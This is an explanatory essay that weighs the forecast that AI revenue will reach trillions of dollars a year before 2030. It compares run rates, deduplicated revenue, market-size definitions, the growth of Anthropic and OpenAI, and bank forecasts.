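# Will advanced AI produce trillions of dollars a year before 2030? How to judge the forecast

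## The forecast and what trillions of dollars a year can mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request, and its newer versions can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies began selling it on a large scale around 2023, and sales have multiplied every year since, from almost nothing. Some heads of AI companies expect sales to reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030, while most economists expect world economic output to stay close to its past trend over the same years. Part of the disagreement is over what "trillions of dollars" means, since it can refer to any of several quantities. Published figures for the size of "the AI market" in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion.

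### Amodei's forecast

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars by 2030 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

Amodei's reasoning rests on two fast curves, one for what AI models can do and one for how AI spreads through the economy. He expects the capability curve to lead soon to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", or transformative capability, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at or above expert level with little supervision. He put 90% on this happening within ten years, and called one to three years a hunch with roughly even odds. The diffusion curve trails the capability curve because a large company has to clear a new tool with its lawyers and security staff, explain it to managers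 and rewrite old software around it. Amodei still thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology. He cites Anthropic's sales, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years. He thought transformative capability might keep sales growing threefold to fivefold a year, or even tenfold, when they were already in the hundreds of billions of dollars, though he granted that no company had ever done this.

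Amodei also described the slowest case he found plausible. Transformative capability arrives in 2028, when revenue has reached the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue takes two more years to reach trillions. Over those two years, revenue would have to slightly more than triple each year to go from $200 billion to $2 trillion, but grow only about 1.8-fold a year to go from $300 billion to $1 trillion. He said this case "takes until 2030", which is at or just past the deadline. Elsewhere in the interview he put the diffusion lag, the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and its wide use for that work, at one or two years. He said he could stretch it to five, though he doubted it would take that long. A five-year lag starting in 2028 would end in 2033.

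The forecast doesn't specify a company. Amodei was talking about the whole industry in much of that conversation, and the forecast has a fair chance only if it is read that way. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That is about a tenth of $2 trillion, so other companies would have to make up the rest.

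Amodei has a commercial interest in being believed. He and his six co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, and the company has signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could total $807 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of them, but it must pay for the rest even if it doesn't get the customers it expects. Its share price and its ability to pay both depend on investors expecting very fast growth. However, he has not staked the company on the date. Fortune reported that he said Anthropic buys computing power cautiously because being wrong about the timing by a single year could bankrupt it. That is some evidence that he means what he says about the uncertainty, but not that his central forecast is right.

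His company has also given investors much larger numbers, which are easy to mistake for the forecast. Nolan described a plan to tell them of a "total addressable market" above $30 trillion. The figure rose to $40 trillion in the prospectus, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is the value that knowledge workers created worldwide in 2025. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it captured the whole market it is targeting, and nobody at Anthropic has forecast sales of that size.

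### Run rate and annual revenue

Amodei and most AI companies quote revenue as an annualised figure, or run rate, which scales recent revenue, usually one month's, up to a full year. Anthropic's formula, which Willison (2026) reproduced from a Reuters Breakingviews column, multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds twelve times the monthly revenue from subscriptions. Annual revenue is what a company earned over twelve months. The two figures are nearly equal for a business that grows slowly, but they differ widely for AI companies. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for the whole of that year was $4.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

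The faster sales grow, the more the run rate at the end of a year exceeds that year's revenue. If sales grow steadily by a factor of *g* each year and the year ends at run rate *R*, the year's revenue is *R* × (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*. The year-end run rate is therefore 1.4 times the year's revenue when sales double, 1.65 times when they triple and about 2.6 times when they grow tenfold. Real companies do not grow this smoothly. Anthropic's sales rose about ninefold in 2025, for which steady growth would give a ratio of 2.5. The actual ratio was about 2, which suggests that much of the growth came earlier in the year than it would have at a steady rate.

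If the industry reaches a run rate of $2 trillion on the last day of 2029 after tripling during the year, it will have earned about $1.2 trillion in 2029. If the run rate only doubled that year, it will have earned about $1.4 trillion. In both cases, the forecast would be right if "trillions in revenue" means a run rate and wrong if it means money earned in a calendar year. The run rate is the more generous reading, but it is also the fair one because Amodei speaks of "annualized revenue."

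### Counting each dollar once

AI companies sell to one another, so adding up their revenues gives too large a total. Exponential View, a British research firm, designed its estimate of the industry's sales to account for this problem, which it illustrated with a coding tool. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* retells the example. A programmer pays the toolmaker $100. The toolmaker pays $60 of that to the company whose AI model the tool uses, and the model company pays $30 of the $60 to the cloud provider whose data centers run the model.

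| Company | Receives | Passes on | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the coding tool | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model company | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Total | $190 | | $100 |

The revenue column adds up to $190, although the customer paid only $100. Deduplicated revenue is what final customers pay, counting each dollar once, so here it is $100. The last column also adds up to $100. It shows value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and along any chain of suppliers the firms' value added sums to what the final customer paid. The example leaves out the electricity the cloud provider buys. Including it would shift part of the provider's $30 of value added to the power company, and the total would still be $100.

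In practice, by two estimates, most of what customers spend goes to data center operators, at the bottom of the chain. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, read Exponential View's charts for the first quarter of 2026 as showing $30 billion from customers, of which application makers kept $2.5 billion, model companies $5 billion and data center operators $22.5 billion. Azeem Azhar, who founded Exponential View, put the model companies' share at 11% in the interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, lower than the 17% that DeLong's figures imply.

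Removing the overlap takes judgment, because the companies' accounts do not show it directly. Anthropic sells partly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts as revenue the full amount billed through them, including the cloud company's share. Adding Anthropic's revenue to those companies' AI revenue therefore counts some of the money twice.

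Exponential View's total also departs a little from a strict definition of deduplicated revenue. It was $110 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, with a run rate of $175 billion. Azhar said that it leaves out China and chip sales but includes what AI companies pay cloud providers for training new models. Investors fund part of that training, so some of the $110 billion did not come from customers. Exame's *IA já movimenta US$ 110 bilhões por ano, aponta estudo* (2026) adds that the firm excludes advertising improved by AI and AI features inside older software. These exclusions keep the estimate conservative today. By 2029 they could determine whether the forecast is judged correct, since much ordinary software and advertising may by then run on AI, and two honest analysts could differ by hundreds of billions of dollars over how much of it to count as AI revenue.

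### Why sizes of the AI market differ fortyfold

Estimates for 2025 show how much such choices can change a total. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four of them. The lowest is from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, which surveyed 495 American executives who buy AI for their companies. Dubach produced the second lowest by adding up run rates at 68 vendors. The other two are from the market research firms IDC and Gartner.

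| Estimate | Amount for 2025 | What the estimator counted |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI that US businesses knowingly buy; no consumers, no chips, no AI features in existing software |
| Dubach's sum of vendors | $100–135 billion | Worldwide run rates at the end of 2025 and in early 2026, with chips removed and some or all resale |
| IDC | $307 billion | Business spending on AI software, hardware and services, older kinds of AI included |
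| Gartner | $1,478 billion | All spending on products and services with AI in them, phones and servers included |

Gartner's total is 40 times Menlo's. Dubach gets from one to the other by subtraction, and most of the difference is between Gartner and IDC. Gartner counts the whole price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to its total and nothing to IDC's. Dubach subtracts $298 billion for smartphones, then takes out personal computers, servers, a large block of services and a wide class of software. The deductions he lists for this step sum to about $1.09 trillion, some $80 billion less than the gap between Gartner and IDC, so his reconciliation is approximate even in its best-documented step.

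He starts with IDC's $307 billion and subtracts resellers' margins, the fees of consultants who install the software, and other items to reach $123 billion, his midpoint for the vendors. Keeping only figures backed by a regulatory filing or by a dollar amount an executive gave on an earnings call leaves $63 billion. This excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private. He then subtracts sales outside the United States and older kinds of AI, which brings him close to Menlo's $37 billion. He concedes that some of this agreement is coincidence. One reason to think so is that Menlo's total includes $12.5 billion that businesses paid for access to AI models, which is the business of the two companies he had excluded.

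By Gartner's definition, the forecast has very nearly come true already. Its figure for 2025 was almost $1.5 trillion, and Dubach cites its projection of $2.5 trillion for 2026. But generative AI models, the product Amodei's company sells, made up only $14.2 billion of the 2025 total, less than 1%. By Menlo's definition, $2 trillion is 54 times the 2025 figure. Newer estimates still use different definitions. The research firm Omdia expects more than $200 billion of AI software revenue in 2026, and according to Business News This Week's *Omdia* (2026), it counts only the part of each product's price that the AI accounts for. Of the four estimates for 2025, Dubach's sum of vendors comes closest to measuring revenue from AI itself without double counting, so it is the natural starting point for testing Amodei's claim.

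### Two thresholds

The revenue threshold is an annual run rate of $2 trillion in deduplicated AI revenue by 31 December 2029. This takes "trillions" in its plain sense and counts the dollars customers actually pay. A lower threshold of $1 trillion is also useful, because a forecaster who was wrong by a factor of two about such a young industry would still have been right about most of what matters.

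Many people take the forecast as a claim about the economy, which requires a different measure: gross domestic product (GDP), the sum of value added across all the firms in an economy. The output threshold is world GDP at least $1 trillion or $2 trillion a year higher, by the same date, than it would have been without AI. No statistical office will publish this number because nobody can observe the world without AI, so economists estimate it, usually as a difference in the level of GDP. For instance, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise be. In a US economy of about $32.5 trillion a year, that is close to $490 billion.

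AI revenue can differ from the gain in output. For example, an insurer that sells $1,000 of policies and buys $300 of goods and services from other firms has value added of $700. Suppose it replaces claims work that cost $100 in wages with an AI service that costs $60, and its sales stay the same. Its purchases rise to $360, so its value added falls to $640. The AI companies gain $60 of value added, which keeps the total at $700, so AI revenue has risen by $60 but GDP has not changed. The insurer's owners gain $40 and its former clerks lose $100. GDP rises only when the clerks produce something elsewhere. If they find work as valuable as their old work, output rises by as much as $100, less whatever the people and machines behind the AI service would otherwise have produced.

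The same trade could happen across the world economy, with AI taking over work that used to cost $2 trillion a year. If AI companies charge 60 cents for each dollar of that work, they collect $1.2 trillion and pass the lower revenue threshold. If the workers they displace stay idle, world output is no higher than before, so the output threshold isn't met. If competition instead pushes the price down to 10 cents and the displaced workers all find equally productive jobs, AI revenue is only $200 billion, well short of either revenue threshold, but output may rise by nearly $2 trillion. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but the outcomes differ because of the price sellers can charge and what happens to the displaced workers.

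AI revenue can also replace another seller's revenue. A firm that cancels a $100 software subscription and spends the money on AI adds $100 to AI revenue and nothing to GDP. Building data centers, by contrast, adds to GDP directly, because GDP includes investment. A construction boom can therefore raise GDP before anyone uses the AI that the data centers will run, to the extent that it does not draw workers and materials away from other building.

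### Value that nobody pays for

Some of the benefit of AI will not appear in revenue or GDP. This includes consumer surplus, the value users receive beyond what they pay, which can be most of the value of a free or very cheap service. Amodei said that if AI helped cure many diseases, pharmaceutical and AI companies would divide some of the gain, and an enormous surplus would go to the people who were cured.

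Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimate this surplus by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. Business Engineer reports their result for the United States as about $14 billion a month, against some $11 billion a month of measured revenue, and concludes that $3 to $4 billion a month is missing from the statistics. That subtraction is right only if the $14 billion is the total value users place on the tools. If it is surplus, what users pay has already been subtracted, and the full $14 billion is missing from GDP. Answers to hypothetical questions about giving something up are also weak evidence, so the result suggests only that the unpaid value is of the same order as the revenue.

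Falling prices widen the gap between value and revenue in the same way. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for better models and cheaper use, it estimates that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Someone who valued AI at the prices of a few years ago could easily report trillions of dollars. Counting only the dollars paid prevents this, but leaves out much of what users gain.

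### How large $2 trillion is

World output is about $120 trillion a year by Nolan's figure, and the prospectus gives $117.2 trillion for 2025. Roughly $50 to $60 trillion of that is income from work. The low end is based on Patel's estimate in the interview, which put wages at upwards of $50 trillion, and the high end is half of world output. At $2 trillion a year, AI would produce a modest 1.7% of world output, equal to 3 to 4% of what the world pays for labour and 5% of the $40 trillion that Anthropic attributes to knowledge work. Reaching that amount would still be unprecedented growth for an industry that barely existed in 2022.

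Amodei separately expects a larger effect on the economy. He told Patel that growth might reach 10 to 20% a year. At 10%, world output would rise by $12 trillion in a year, six times the higher output mark of $2 trillion. The revenue forecast could come true without such growth, so an economist who expects output to stay near its trend could accept it. World output usually grows by about 3% a year, or $3.6 trillion, so an AI contribution of $2 trillion, built up over several years, would equal less than seven months of normal growth.

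## Measuring AI revenue and projecting it to 2030

Whether AI revenue can pass $1 trillion or $2 trillion by the end of 2029 depends on how large it is now and how fast it will grow. Many of the figures for both come from companies that are selling shares and from the banks that help them. The figures also follow different accounting rules and refer to different dates, so a forecaster has to adjust them to the same rules and date before projecting revenue.

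### Sales at Anthropic and OpenAI

The longest series covers Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell far more access to AI models than any other developer. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, adds the two companies' run rates together up to August 2026. The last row below extends that series with the $81 billion run rate that Anthropic disclosed for the end of October, as NDTV Profit reported, and OpenAI's run rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September.

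| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the row above, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |
| October 2026 | $131 billion | 2.4 to 2.9 times |

The 7.5 in the fourth row is an extrapolation. Sales rose 3.5-fold in about seven and a half months, which would be 7.5-fold over a year at the same rate. But they grew by a quarter between August and October. That is an annual rate of 2.9-fold if the August figure describes the middle of the month, or 2.4-fold if it describes the end of July, when Anthropic reportedly reached the $65 billion that makes up most of the August figure.

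Growth rates taken over a month or two are even less stable. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, a pace that would multiply it by 1.7 in a year. It then gained $10 billion in October, a pace that would multiply it by 4.9 in a year. Projecting these two rates to 2029 gives very different results, so a full year of growth is the shortest period worth extrapolating.

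The levels are uncertain too, especially the early ones, which come from press reports and leaked investor papers. In an earlier dataset, Epoch AI allowed for an error of about 30% either way in each reported figure and about two weeks in its date. It listed OpenAI at $1.6 billion at the end of 2023 and Anthropic at $100 million that October, for a total of about $1.7 billion, compared with $2.1 billion in the later series. Outside estimates can also be higher than the companies' own figures. In July, Axios reported an estimate of about $120 billion for the two together, with Anthropic at around $71 billion, but according to Anthropic's own disclosure, it reached that level at the end of September. Errors of this size affect a long projection less than they seem to, because they are spread over several years.

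### Full price and net share

The two companies record sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (You and Bye). Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. If the customer switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's and still paid $100, the two companies' combined revenue would rise by $20.

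Counting partners' gross revenue can make a large difference. In late September a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI was circulating among investors. In October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion, and the company attributed the difference to partners' gross revenue. That account comes from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of hostile market commentary, though NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* also mentions a gap of around $20 billion. If the whole $20 billion is what customers paid partners for OpenAI's models, then by Anthropic's way of counting, OpenAI's $70 billion was almost level with Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September.

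The revenue threshold counts what final customers pay, so the full price is the right basis for testing the forecast. On that basis, the combined $131 billion is too low, perhaps by about $20 billion. The same accounting problem affects comparisons of the two companies' annual sales. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026 and that OpenAI expects $35 billion for itself, but warns that the accounting makes the two hard to compare.

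### Did the sector's revenue double in four months?

Exponential View's estimates cover the whole AI industry outside China. They put its run rate at $175 billion in June and, according to *Madness and mayhem* (Azhar, 2026), $345 billion in October. A projection from the October figure favours Amodei much more than one from the June figure, so it matters whether the two measure the same thing.

The June total left out chips, AI-improved advertising, AI features in older software and financing, according to InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026). Azhar mentions no change to these exclusions where he gives the October total, but there are two reasons to suspect that the figures do not belong to one continuous series.

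The firm's October figures don't match its June estimate if growth was steady. Azhar says revenue was 4.2 times its level a year earlier, or about 43% growth a quarter. If the sector grew steadily at that pace to reach an annualized $345 billion in October, it would have been at about $214 billion in June, which is $39 billion more than the firm published at the time. The October figures do agree with one another, since steady growth at that pace would have brought in $183 billion over the twelve months, and Azhar reports $188 billion. The firm has most likely raised its estimates for earlier months, because it found more revenue or broadened what it counts. Otherwise the quarterly growth rate would have had to double, from roughly a third between early 2026 and June to two thirds afterwards. The one-third rate is based on the $30 billion that DeLong read off the firm's charts for the first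 quarter.

The other reason is that the two largest model companies did not speed up. Interpolating You and Bye's figures puts Anthropic and OpenAI together at about $87 billion in June, about half of the sector. By October they were at $131 billion, or 38%. Their revenue grew by half in those four months, while everyone else's grew about 2.4-fold, from about $88 billion to $214 billion. Omdia's *AI software revenue to surpass $200 billion in 2026* (2026) describes triple-digit annual growth in the AI business of the big cloud companies, which is much slower than 2.4-fold in four months.

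Part of the rise may come from training bills, which Exponential View counts and investors partly fund. Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI $122 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Understanding AI (2026), so their training bills could have grown much faster than their sales. Exponential View's total would then rise even if it still counted the same kinds of revenue, but it would move further from deduplicated revenue.

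The $345 billion figure is still the most recent estimate of the quantity being forecast, and the October figures are at least consistent with each other. A cautious forecaster can also use a second starting point of about $282 billion, which is June's $175 billion grown at 43% a quarter for four months.

### Slower growth since the summer

The clearest sign of a slowdown is at OpenAI. The company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report. An anonymous source in the report said this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage,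 so a dip in heavy users' activity lowers it immediately. The report attributes the slowdown to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI responded that it is still in the very early stages of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to its advertising sales, which have reached an annualised $3 billion.

Two months of flat revenue after a strong quarter are weak evidence about revenue in 2029. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). That annualizes to $40 billion, well below the $50 billion run rate at the end of September, so much of the growth came late in the quarter, when GPT-6 went on sale.

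Anthropic's third quarter followed the opposite pattern. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* that the company booked nearly $17 billion. Annualized, that is about $68 billion, only a little below the $71 billion run rate at the end of the quarter, so revenue must have grown by only about a tenth during those three months. Azhar gives Anthropic's quarterly growth as 45%, down from 147%, but most of that 45% reflects a jump that had already happened by early July.

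Azhar does not see this as a stall. He considers the 147% an outlier and 45% a quarter the pace of the whole AI economy. He adds that Anthropic's revenue is still up about 1,000% on the year, and that large companies outside technology tell his firm they plan to spend more in 2027. But his comparison relies on the sector's growth rate of 43% a quarter, which depends on the October estimate, and it is doubtful that this estimate is consistent with the June figure.

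Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic's third quarter was slower partly because some of its customers went to OpenAI. Freedom Bunker describes a chart in which OpenAI's share of business spending on the two companies rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the release of GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily between models, so they exaggerate how readily ordinary companies change supplier. But switching cannot explain why the two companies' combined growth has slowed, because customers who move from one to the other stay in the total.

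Prices have also been falling. OpenAI doubled its sales to businesses in the third quarter with the help of discounts meant to undercut Anthropic, Mint reports, and many of the heaviest users have begun to move to cheaper models. Price cuts can still raise revenue if customers use much more as a result, but otherwise usage can grow without increasing revenue.

You and Bye had already noticed in August that growth might be slowing within the year. The two companies nearly doubled their combined run rate in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double it again. You and Bye warned against taking these intervals literally because the dates and amounts are uncertain. Even the slower doubling was faster than any in 2025. Later figures show a further and larger drop in growth, to between 2.4 and 2.9 times a year. That is still remarkable for companies of this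 size, since You and Bye note that technology companies with sales above $1 billion very rarely grow by more than 100% a year.

### How fast revenue has to grow

If revenue runs at *R* now and has *n* years to reach *T*, it has to grow by a factor of (*T* ÷ *R*)^(1/*n*) each year. From the end of October 2026 to the end of 2029 is three years and two months, so *n* is 3.17. For the lower threshold, $1,000 billion divided by $345 billion is 2.90, and 2.90^(1/3.17) is 1.40, so revenue has to grow by 40% a year.

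| Starting run rate, October 2026 | Yearly growth needed for $1 trillion | Yearly growth needed for $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sector, latest estimate: $345 billion | 1.40 times | 1.74 times |
| Whole sector, June estimate carried forward: $282 billion | 1.49 times | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only: $131 billion | 1.90 times | 2.37 times |

The sector grew 4.2-fold over the past year, so any of these rates would be a steep slowdown. The starting point matters less than it might seem. If the true sector figure were 30% above $345 billion, the growth needed to reach $2 trillion would fall from 74% to 60% a year, and if it were 30% below, the growth needed would rise to 95%.

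The last row shows how fast the two companies would have to grow to reach $2 trillion on their own. They would need to grow about 2.4-fold a year for more than three years, which is at the low end of their pace since August. The forecast covers the whole industry, and Google, application makers and cloud providers also sell AI, so comparing only the two companies' revenue with the $2 trillion target is a stricter test than the forecast requires.

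AI revenue is unlikely to keep growing at a constant multiple. If it kept growing 4.2-fold a year, by about the end of 2030 it would equal the output of the entire world economy. You and Bye make the same point with a slower rate. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would match world output in about six years. They use this calculation to show that within six years either growth must slow or AI will have reshaped the economy, not to forecast revenue.

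They also describe how a technology company's growth usually slows as it matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year, and then to 20 or 30%. The next table applies three growth paths to the three starting points. In the first path, revenue triples in the year to October 2027, doubles in the next year and grows 50% in the year after. In the second, the slowdown starts a year sooner, so revenue doubles, then grows 50%, then 25%. In the third, revenue grows 50% every year. Each path keeps its last rate for the last two months before the deadline.

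| Path | From $345 billion | From $282 billion | From $131 billion (two companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, then 2, then 1.5 | $3.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2, then 1.5, then 1.25 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Steady 1.5 | $1.2 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

On the first path, the sector's annual revenue passes $1 trillion in about October 2027 and $2 trillion a year later, well before 2030. On the second, it passes $1 trillion before 2030 but not $2 trillion. The slowdown begins just one year earlier on the second path, but the two paths end about $2 trillion apart. If revenue instead grows steadily by a factor of 1.5 a year from $345 billion, it reaches $1 trillion in mid-2029 and $2 trillion in early 2031.

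Omdia's forecast is lower than all of these. The firm expects AI software revenue to grow by an average of 30% a year from 2025 to 2031, with 2026 an exceptional year. At 30% a year, the $345 billion would grow to about $790 billion at the end of 2029, below even the lower threshold. Omdia's own base is narrower in some ways but also includes older kinds of AI. Omdia puts 2026 revenue at more than $200 billion, double the 2024 level, which implies a 2025 figure between $100 billion and $200 billion. Six years of 30% growth would raise that to between $480 billion and $970 billion in 2031, two years after the deadline. Omdia sells forecasts but has no other product that depends on the outcome. Its 30% average seems hard to reconcile with the 139% growth in generative AI that it expects for 2026 alone.

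### One adoption curve or many

Which path is right depends on why revenue has grown so fast. Sales of new products usually follow an S-curve. They start slowly, multiply as more customers adopt the product, and level off once most people who want it have it. You and Bye ask whether each new level of AI capability starts its own S-curve or the whole market is on a single curve that will level off.

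OpenAI's revenue history shows what one growth curve looks like. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold rise, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024 as the first rush ended. In late 2025, around the time of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, AI agents that write software on their own became good enough for professional use, and growth sped up again. Coding agents may be a second curve on top of the first, with more to follow as AI learns to manage large projects or do other office work. Or the burst of 2026 may be the last major growth spurt, after which the slowdown that began in 2024 will resume.

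Revenue figures alone cannot yet show whether AI will produce trillions of dollars a year before 2030. The standard S-curve, the logistic, gives revenue as *R* = *K* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the market's ceiling, *k* sets the speed of adoption and *m* is the date when revenue reaches half the ceiling. Two logistic curves with very different ceilings can both pass through the sector's revenue of about $82 billion in October 2025 ($345 billion divided by 4.2) and $345 billion in October 2026.

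| Ceiling of the curve | October 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.76 trillion | $0.99 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

The same two data points are therefore consistent with AI revenue just short of the lower threshold and with revenue more than double the higher one. But the curves separate quickly, with revenue growing 2.2-fold in the coming year under the lower ceiling and 3.6-fold under the higher one. An accurate measurement of the sector a year from now should therefore give strong evidence about which ceiling is closer, provided the definition doesn't change.

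The evidence so far is mixed. Growth was faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster again in early 2026. The growth rate on a single logistic curve falls from the start, so at least one new curve must have begun. The slowdown since the summer is consistent with the coding curve starting to flatten. To keep up its recent pace, Anthropic may need several more products as successful as its coding agent in the coming months, according to Understanding AI. In one large sample, the share of companies paying for Anthropic's or OpenAI's products has also levelled off.

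You and Bye argue that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stopped improving then, because customers would still be catching up with what the models can do. This argument concerns the lower threshold and gives no date for reaching it. The condition is also demanding. Revenue would have to grow 2.3-fold in the ten months from October's $131 billion, or about 2.7-fold a year, which is in the upper half of the range of the companies' growth rates since August.

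### What companies and their banks forecast

Anthropic's public offering in November produced several long-range forecasts, nearly all of them from people with something to sell.

| Forecast for 2030 | Amount | Growth a year from 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, for Anthropic | $636 billion or $685 billion | 1.86 or 1.90 times | Lead bank on Anthropic's offering |
| William Blair, for Anthropic | $414 billion | 1.67 times | Investment bank with no role in the offering |
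| OpenAI, for itself | $446 billion | 1.89 times | Raising money from the investors it told |

The growth rates start from 2026 revenue of $53 billion for Anthropic, which is Goldman's forecast, and $35 billion for OpenAI, which is the company's own. The highest forecast for Anthropic comes from a bank that earns fees from the offering, and the lowest comes from William Blair, which doesn't. That would fit with commercial interest pushing estimates up, but two banks are too few to establish it, and William Blair's forecast is still very large.

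The press has reported two different amounts for Goldman's forecast. Stanciuc gives $685 billion, with $586 billion from businesses and about $100 billion from other customers, citing a Bloomberg story of 10 November that relied on a person familiar with the estimates. Mint, writing in the week of the offering, gives $636 billion. Neither explains the difference. Goldman may have lowered its estimate between the two reports, or the lower figure may leave out some of the revenue from other customers. The $49 billion difference is about 7% of the higher figure and matters far less than the gap of at least $222 billion between Goldman and William Blair.

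Stanciuc also says that Goldman's forecast runs well ahead of Anthropic's own, which reportedly put revenue at $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, but the two forecasts are for different years. A company that grew at a constant rate from $53 billion in 2026 to $685 billion in 2030 would take in about $190 billion in 2028, so Goldman's analysts and Anthropic may expect roughly the same path. The date also matters for the industry's total, because Nolan placed Anthropic's target of close to $200 billion at the end of the decade. If the company expects that much in 2028, it is considerably more bullish than his account implies.

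These forecasts can't be compared directly with the revenue thresholds, because they give revenue for the calendar year 2030 and the thresholds are run rates on the last day of 2029. If a company's run rate is *R* at the start of a year and grows by a factor *g* during it, the company books *R* × (*g* − 1) ÷ ln *g* over the year. If the run rate grows 1.5 times in 2030, booked revenue is 1.23 times the opening run rate, and if it grows 1.9 times, booked revenue is 1.40 times the opening run rate. Adding OpenAI's $446 billion to each of the forecasts for Anthropic gives between $860 billion and $1,131 billion for 2030. Dividing by these multiples, the two companies' combined run rate at the end of 2029 would be between about $610 billion and $920 billion.

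The implied revenue for the whole sector depends on the two companies' share of it, which was 38% of Exponential View's total in October and about half in June. If their share is still half in 2029, total revenue would be between $1.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. If it is 38%, the range is $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The forecasts exceed the lower threshold in every case, but exceed the higher one only if the two companies' share is as low as it was in October and the more optimistic numbers for Anthropic prove right. Amodei's forecast of "trillions" is somewhat more ambitious than what his own bankers are telling investors.

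### How past forecasts turned out

Anthropic has badly underestimated its own growth. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Its run rate passed the top of that range in the first quarter, more than tripling from $9 billion, and by October was three to four times the December target. Goldman's figure for 2026 also looks low. If the growth rates Azhar quotes refer to booked revenue in the second and third quarters, Anthropic took in about $33 billion from January to September. The $53 billion forecast then leaves a little under $20 billion for the fourth quarter, less than the company would earn if sales stayed at October's level. A bank has reason to publish a current-year figure that its client can beat, so a low forecast for 2026 is weak evidence of how good Goldman's 2030 estimate is.

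OpenAI's forecasts, by contrast, have been too high. It missed its outlook for the fourth quarter, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April that it had fallen short of earlier targets for users and revenue. In October it told investors that it expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Freedom Bunker, and with one month left it was still at $50 billion. Freedom Bunker also reports that the company is planning for $105 billion of revenue in 2027. To book that much, a company that starts the year at a run rate of $50 billion would have to grow about 3.8-fold by the end of it, to around $190 billion.

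These two records do not provide a reliable forecasting method, but they show roughly how large forecasting errors can be. Within about a year, one company's target was too low by a factor of three or more and the other's was too high by a fifth or more, and forecasts for 2030 cover a period four times as long.

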